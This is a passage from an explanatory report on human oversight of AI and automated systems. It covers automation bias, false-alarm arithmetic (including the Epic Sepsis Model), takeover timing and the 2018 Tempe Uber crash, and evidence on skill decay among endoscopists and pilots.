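Labellers are open to the same bias, and its effects can last longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer. A model trained on such annotations may learn the errors of the system that suggested them.

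### Why most alarms can be false

When a condition is rare, most alarms can be false, like ten in every eleven of the mammography aid's flags. A simpler example makes it easier to see what would help. Take a condition that 1% of people have, and a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. In general:

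Share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table shows what happens when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| System and population | True alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
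| Specificity rises to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Prevalence rises to 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Reducing false alarms gives people much more reason to believe an alarm, while catching more of the true cases adds little. But the easy way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for flagging, which makes the system miss more true cases.

Omissions are hard to catch because of the same arithmetic. In the original example, the system leaves 9,415 people unflagged, and ten of them have the condition. Someone who rechecks the unflagged cases will come across a missed one about once in every 940, which is the sort of rare event that people stop noticing on a long watch.

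A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before anyone evaluated it independently. A 2021 evaluation across 38,455 hospitalisations found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Sánchez. Only 12% of alerts were correct. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

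These figures imply that sepsis occurred in about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations. The model would have caught about 22 of those cases and raised about 159 false alarms. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts would usually have been right, and one who assumed that patients without alerts did not have sepsis would have missed two-thirds of the cases. Neither could easily have discovered how well the model performed, because staff see alerts one patient at a time.

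Epic has since revised the model, so the 2021 figures describe an older version. Untested systems remain a wider problem. Sánchez cites a 2026 review of AI tools for high-risk pregnancy, which found that most evaluations still use past records and few track how a tool affects live care.

The same kind of false alarm can create extra work for some doctors and lead others to stop using a system. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about systems that highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Some earlier studies had counted 26 or 27 false alarms per procedure, most of them brief. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, mid-career doctors had learned to ignore the false ones, and most late-career doctors had stopped using the system. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a general pattern by career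 stage.

### Which remedies have evidence

Some evidence suggests that displays help when they add new information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes from the group that ran the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with recommendations from a newer version, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

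The traffic light resembles an air traffic controller's second tool because it comes from models other than the one that gave the advice. But the trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch. With real errors, all the models could make the same mistake, and the light would then be green even though the advice was wrong.

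Explanations have a weaker record. In an earlier experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that showing doctors an LLM's reasoning didn't undo the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that results vary because explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone.

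Accountability is a popular proposal for reducing automation bias, and Dratsch recommended it to RSNA, but the experimental support is thin. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an investigator who asks operators what they checked should compare their answers with a recording.

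A second person may help less than it seems. If two people each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. But two people who look at the same screen and trust the same system aren't independent. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong directives. Those crews worked together. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram separately, with only one seeing the AI's marks, would have a better chance of catching its errors.

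The same experiment found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This fits the mammography results, in which experienced readers dismissed false marks but missed unmarked cancers. It is harder to train people to look for problems a system has missed than to question its output.

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation plants in routine work, and later withdraws, to see whether people catch them. The medical experiments planted errors to measure participants' performance, so they don't show that seeding makes people better at catching real errors. Seeding might help, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability varied. But occasional planted errors are not the same as variable reliability, and they take up time that staff could spend on real cases.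 The case for using seeding to measure how many errors people catch is stronger.

Designers can also reduce the omissions that people have to catch. Taib and colleagues suggest that developers focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers can often dismiss false marks, but they warn against simply adding marks. AuntMinnie reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

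### Can it be rational to miss rare errors?

One objection is that much of this behaviour is sensible. Attention is limited, and a person who keeps checking a system that is nearly always right has less time for other work. On this view, experiments that count missed failures but not the time saved make efficient people look careless.

The argument has some force. A check is worth making when p × d × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, V is the value of catching it and c is the value of the time and other resources the check takes. In the earlier example, ten of 9,415 unflagged people have the condition. If a radiologist rechecks them at 25 seconds each and catches 71% of the missed cases, she will spend about nine hours for each case she finds. If she catches only 39%, as readers using AI did in Taib and colleagues'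 study, she will spend nearly 17. A hospital might reasonably decide that she could save more lives by spending those hours on other work.

Large trials suggest that the benefits of relying on AI can outweigh the drawbacks. In a Swedish mammography trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut readings by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign of what screening had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76 per 1,000).

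The definition of complacency already allows for this, because a person who checks as often as the system's reliability and the stakes warrant isn't complacent. But to choose that rate, people need to know how often the system is wrong and in what kinds of case, which the staff who used the Epic model didn't know. A radiologist who rarely checks is also less likely to notice when drift or an update has made the system worse, so she may keep checking rarely after the system's performance no longer justifies it.

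The objection also doesn't explain all the experimental results. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, students did worse at the flight task with the aid than without it, which is hard to describe as efficient. Limited attention is a better explanation for why people fail to check an answer than for why they accept a wrong one after checking.

Where the objection holds, it weakens the case for relying on human oversight. If a radiologist is right not to recheck the images the system didn't flag, she isn't a safeguard against the cancers among them. The hospital may still be right to use the system, but it has to justify that by the system's own error rate and any other checks it has.

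## Taking over from an AI system, and handing back

A takeover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person while the system is operating. A driver alerted to take over on a motorway has much less time than a radiologist checking an AI aid, and she may have been reading when the alert sounded.

### Planned and sudden takeovers

Either the system or the person can start a takeover, with or without warning.

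| Warning | Started by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | System | A car nears the end of its mapped route and alerts the driver before it disengages |
| Planned | Person | A pilot switches off the autopilot to land by hand |
| Sudden | System | A sensor fails, and the alert sounds as the system disengages |
| Sudden | Person | A driver brakes because she has seen a hazard that the car has missed |

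Both of the system's takeovers in the table are based on an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the vehicle's design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Takeovers started by the driver are harder to study because there is no alert to time them from. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines such takeovers on real roads, in cars with Level 2 automation. SAE International, an engineering body, defines these levels, which differ from EASA's. At SAE Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road, while at Level 3 she may do something else until the car signals her to take over. The study measures when the driver first acts relative to when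 the system disengages, as recorded in the car's log.

The person taking over may also be off site, like the controllers in a remote tower, who direct an airport's traffic from another location. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype assistant that does a remote controller's repetitive tasks while the controller watches, ready to step in if, for example, an aircraft fails to leave the runway. Remote operators depend on cameras and a data link for information, and may supervise several vehicles.

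### Out of the loop

People who take over from automation often have poor situation awareness because the system has been doing the work. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Slides by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, divide it into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble working out what state everything is in.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. The help ranged from none to full automation. At the levels in between, the system recommended a choice, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

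After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had made the decisions themselves throughout. They still knew the basic facts, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. People who had kept some control lost less awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone watching a program choose a route can read the traffic and distance information without weighing one against the other, as they would have to if they were choosing the route themselves.

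This suggests that a designer should leave people some of the decisions, but which part of the task is automated matters too. In a simulated control task with 30 participants, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that, in normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Neither experiment put anyone in danger, so the results are more useful for explaining why a driver might be slow to take over than for predicting how long she will take.

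### From alert to action

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when her car detects a stopped lorry ahead and signals her to take over. She has to notice the signal, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act.

A person taking over from an AI system will probably notice a sound or a vibration sooner than a light. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over. In the few that compared types of alert directly, sounds and vibrations each shortened the average takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual alert.

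Once she looks up, she has to find the lorry, judge how fast she is approaching it and check whether the next lane is free. She can't choose sensibly between braking and steering round it until she has done this. To act, she also has to put down the phone and move her hands and feet to the controls. These steps overlap, since her hands can move while she is still looking.

The AI system itself can slow down the operator's understanding. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, engineers at the company Synoptix, imagine an AI tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into an airport's landing sequence. They map the points at which the controller and the tool exchange information, then ask how each exchange could fail. The recommendation might keep changing, or take the controller too long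 to understand. The controller could then ignore the tool or follow it blindly. They based the example on a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

A sudden event can also disrupt thinking directly. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a startled pilot's thinking is usually impaired for about 20 seconds. One prototype it describes directs the pilot to the instruments that matter.

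### Why hands come before understanding

Many experiments measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10%. She can do either before she knows what she is trying to avoid, so a short takeover time may show that she moved quickly but reveal little about whether she made the right movement. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers were under high mental workload and had little time.

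*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes immediate responses, such as looking up and pressing the switch that changes the driving mode, from slower, conscious ones. Drivers with better situation awareness made the immediate responses sooner. The conscious responses depended more on the driver's spare mental capacity. So a car may record that the driver has taken control while she is still working out what to do.

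In one experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. But recognising an alert is much easier than understanding the traffic around the car.

### How many seconds are enough?

At 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h, a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds. If the driver gets an alert 300 metres from a stopped lorry, she has less than ten seconds to start braking, because the car also needs room to stop:

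Time left to start braking = warning time − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If she brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she has 10 − 30 ÷ 14, or about 7.9 seconds. With gentler braking at 4 metres per second squared, she has 6.25 seconds.

Those figures appear to leave a comfortable margin over the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, in which the car would travel about 82 metres. But the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people generally take over more slowly when they are given more time. They may use the extra time well, for instance by checking the mirrors, so Zhang and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for the shortest possible takeover.

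Drivers who had been holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Many experiments therefore show faster takeovers than ordinary driving would, where months could pass between takeovers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, reports that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

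The biggest limitation of average takeover times is that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and an average can't show how common those drivers are. If one driver in 1,000 needs more than ten seconds, a fleet with a million takeovers a year will have about 1,000 that take longer than that. Experimenters also sometimes left people who never responded out of the average. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish a safe time budget. Earlier reviews they cite did give figures. In one, less than seven seconds was judged insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and in another, ten seconds seemed adequate.

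UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, also uses a figure of ten seconds. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. After the system asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The system must also monitor whether the driver is available, which should catch some of the slowest cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

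The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. A car travels 167 metres in ten seconds at the lower speed and 361 metres at the higher one. Long warnings therefore require long-range sensors. The radar on Uber's test vehicle reached at most 180 metres, which a car covers in six seconds at 30 metres a second.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB used the vehicle's data and its inward-facing camera to reconstruct the last six seconds before the vehicle hit her.

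| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
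| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected her early enough but couldn't predict where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

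Uber suppressed braking for a second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was meant to recognise the hazard and take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her when it began. If the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after that second, it would not brake hard even to make the impact less severe. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for her to take over, since even the fastest average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' data was 0.69 seconds.

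The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the car left a bend only 3.9 seconds before impact, and she would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop in time. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' Level 2 experiments took 2.14 seconds on average, though Uber's operators might have reacted faster because they were supposed to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls.

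Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

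About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. That person had recorded unusual events, which the driver could now do on a simpler tablet interface. The change let Uber run more cars, but it also removed someone who could have helped watch the road and might have objected to the driver's phone use.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching television at the wheel is an extreme form of complacency, but Uber had reason to expect distracted operators, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, even though it seldom checked its camera recordings. Its emergency design still relied on the operator watching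 the road.

Uber resumed testing that December, at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car and a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing emergency braking by its own system.

### Handing control back

The operator had taken over without difficulty earlier in the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet, and switched the system back on after another ten seconds.

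Returning control to the system is also risky, because the person has to judge whether it is fit to resume. To hand control back, Uber's operators pulled up a red knob and pressed a silver button, which worked only on a mapped route. The car could check its location, but the operator had to check for conditions such as heavy rain or snow, in which Uber didn't allow testing. The operator also needed to know why the system had disengaged, since a fault that had just cleared might return.

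A person can also give the system the wrong instruction. SA Technologies' slides list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg, where the crew may have been wrong about which mode the autopilot was in. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees. If the system clearly shows what it is about to do, the person has a chance to notice such a mistake before moving on to another task.

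### Handover between shifts

Control can also pass from one operator to another while the system keeps running. The new operator then starts out of the loop, even if the old one was fully aware of the situation. The process operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason.

A shift handover should cover what the system is doing, what it can't currently do and what has recently gone wrong, including faults that seem to have cleared. A poor handover contributed to the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift's maintenance work had left it without a safety valve.

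Handing over a learned system is harder because some of its problems don't appear as faults. A radiologist may notice in the morning that an aid is flagging unusually many images from one scanner. The aid's status light is still green, so the afternoon radiologist will know about the problem only if her colleague mentions it. A written log helps if the next operator reads it. Uber's operators recorded odd behaviour on a tablet and reported disengagements to a supervisor, but reports to supervisors or developers don't automatically reach the next operator.

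### Better takeovers, or none?

To improve takeovers, Zhang and colleagues recommend training and preparing drivers, and forbidding handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible. They expect less from new kinds of alert, which may only slightly improve average takeover time. They also want cars to give drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or messages from other vehicles.

The alternative is to have the system reach a safe state on its own, so that no one has to take over urgently. Regulation No. 157 partly takes this approach. The car requests a takeover but must reach a safe state itself if the driver doesn't respond. This avoids relying on the slowest drivers, who may have to wake up or put down a phone before they can act. After the Tempe crash, Uber made a similar change by letting its system brake hard without waiting for the operator.

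But a safe state isn't always available. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and pilots train to take over if an automatic landing fails. Even a car takes time to stop. At 130 km/h, slowing at 4 metres per second squared takes nine seconds and 163 metres, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test vehicles, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking, but they suggest why Uber worried about false alarms. After Uber removed the suppression, it reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking, though only at speeds of up to 25 mph.

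The case for an automatic safe state is stronger for urgent failures on the road, because no training can guarantee that every driver will respond within a few seconds. People are better suited to the tasks that follow, such as deciding whether a stopped car can go on, because they then have time to understand the situation.

Both approaches depend on the system detecting that it is in trouble. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system could notify its operator when it nears the limits of the conditions it was built for, but warn that these limits can be hard to detect. In Tempe, the driving system reported no faults and detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. A separate safety system can help because it assesses the danger independently. Volvo's might well have saved Herzberg, but Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection for speeds of up to 43 mph,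 and Uber's car was travelling slightly faster than that when it first detected her.

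## Loss of skill when the system does the work

An operator who takes over in time may still do the task badly, because a machine has been doing it for years. Bainbridge predicted this would happen in process plants. Researchers have since looked for the effect in pilots and, more recently, in doctors who use AI, where the results conflict.

### What counts as skill decay

Skill decay is the loss of a skill that a person once had, through lack of practice. Researchers look for it in unaided performance, which is how well someone does the task when the AI system is absent. But a low unaided score can have other causes. Suppose a hospital switches off its mammography aid, and its radiologists find fewer cancers than the hospital's radiologists did before the aid arrived:

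- One radiologist trained with the aid and never learned to read well without it. She needs teaching, since she has no earlier skill to recover.
- Another can still recognise the cancers but has got into the habit of waiting for the aid's marks, so she searches less thoroughly. She may improve as soon as someone points this out.
- A third searches as hard as ever but no longer recognises faint tumours that she would once have caught. Only her skill has decayed, and she needs practice.

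Medical papers often use "deskilling" without separating losing a skill from never having learned it or making less effort, and a single test with the aid switched off can't distinguish between them. Earlier scores would show whether a radiologist ever had the skill. Retesting her when she knows that the aid is off and that someone is checking her work would show how much of the loss was due to reduced effort.

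Some skills also fade without harming anyone. For example, few hospital staff could now develop an X-ray film in a darkroom.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a typical person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

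People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and lost more on tasks that required accuracy than on tasks that required speed. Finding a faint tumour is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so it should be among the more vulnerable skills. But the people in these studies had stopped practising altogether, whereas a radiologist with an AI aid still looks at images every day. The figure for long gaps is also less certain than it looks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

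Airline pilots show a similar contrast between physical and cognitive skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. With only the autopilot off, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed steering instructions from the flight director. With the flight director off too, they had to work out from the instruments where to steer. In the hardest condition, they had no automation and had to remember where they were and where they should be going.

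Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work". The experiment compared levels of automation and did not follow pilots over time, so it cannot show how good they had once been at these tasks.

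Recent practice seems to help people keep their skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flight practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. However, pilots who fly by hand more often may be better at it for other reasons, such as enjoying it more.

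### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can become cancerous. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

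Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system that marks polyps at the end of 2021. In a trial at these centres, the system was on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give endoscopists time to get used to the system.

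The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69).

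The endoscopists may not have lost any skill, though, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Nobody can check whether the endoscopists were hurrying, because the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

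When the endoscopists used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was more than they found without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced, though the difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. Both later rates could have been lower because the endoscopists were tired, because their patients had fewer adenomas, or because the endoscopists had started to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

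The fall also varied between endoscopists and between centres. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell further at centres where they had been higher before the AI arrived. People who do unusually well in one period often do less well in the next even if nothing has changed. This may explain some of the variation, but it can't easily explain why the whole group got worse.

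If the AI did cause the fall, a change of habit is a better explanation than skill decay. The endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience and kept practising. They did only 18% fewer unaided colonoscopies in the second period than in the first, and another 734 with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. An endoscopist who searches the screen less when the AI is on might easily do the same when it is off.

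The consequences for patients are also unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI. Over 5,013 colonoscopies, it measured how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

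| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

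The experienced group's results are more informative about skill decay. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning, and their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was gone.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and 53 endoscopists worked both with and without it. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. It tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each procedure depending on the result. When the total is plotted, a lasting change in performance changes the slope of the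 line.

In the unaided procedures, endoscopists whose detection rate was at least 25% before the AI was introduced continued to improve, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study excluded beginners and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

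### Why the studies may disagree

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no beginners |
| Use of AI at the time of the later unaided procedures | On other days | None | In other rooms |
| Period | About three months before and three after | November 2021 to June 2025 | 2021 to 2023 |
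| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Trend in adenoma detection |
| Unaided performance | Fell | No significant change | Improved or stayed the same |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may do worse without AI only while they use it at other times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. That would fit a change of habit, which could disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. But the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection didn't decline. Perhaps endoscopists do worse in the first few months and then adjust, and a three-year trend doesn't show the early decline. No study has tested this.

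The choice of outcome may also help explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. Most of the extra adenomas that AI helps endoscopists find are small. An endoscopist who had stopped looking carefully for tiny polyps would have a lower adenoma detection rate, but might find just as many polyps of 5 mm or more.

Even the adenoma detection rate may be a poor measure of what patients need, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that the Japanese endoscopists found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI distracts them with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues, in their *Reply to Henry and East*, put the numbers at 31 without AI and 16 with it. They answer that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether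 anyone found them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study hadn't measured. This is plausible, but unmeasured differences could also have affected the adenoma results.

Much of the disagreement may be due to chance. For experienced endoscopists in Norway, the odds ratio for polyp detection after AI versus before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A true odds ratio of 0.8, which would reduce a detection rate of 28% to about 24%, lies within both intervals. The Norwegian trial therefore can't rule out a moderate loss, and the Polish study may have overestimated one. Simply averaging the two results would be misleading because the studies measured different things.

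A better test would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI at intervals. If the AI group did worse at first but recovered within days of stopping, habit would be the likely cause. A slow recovery that depended on practice would suggest skill decay. Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals have little basis for predicting how their own endoscopists would perform without AI, so they have good reason to measure it.

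### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Organisations partly control how much skill their staff lose, because they choose how much practice to pay for. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, modelled this choice for an organisation that uses human reviewers and an automated checker to find errors, for example in software changes. In the model, practice keeps the reviewers skilled but takes up working time, and the checker sometimes breaks down.

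The model measures how well people and checker together distinguish errors from sound work, using an index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who flags errors and sound work equally often has a d′ of zero. Independent sources of evidence add up in the square of d′:

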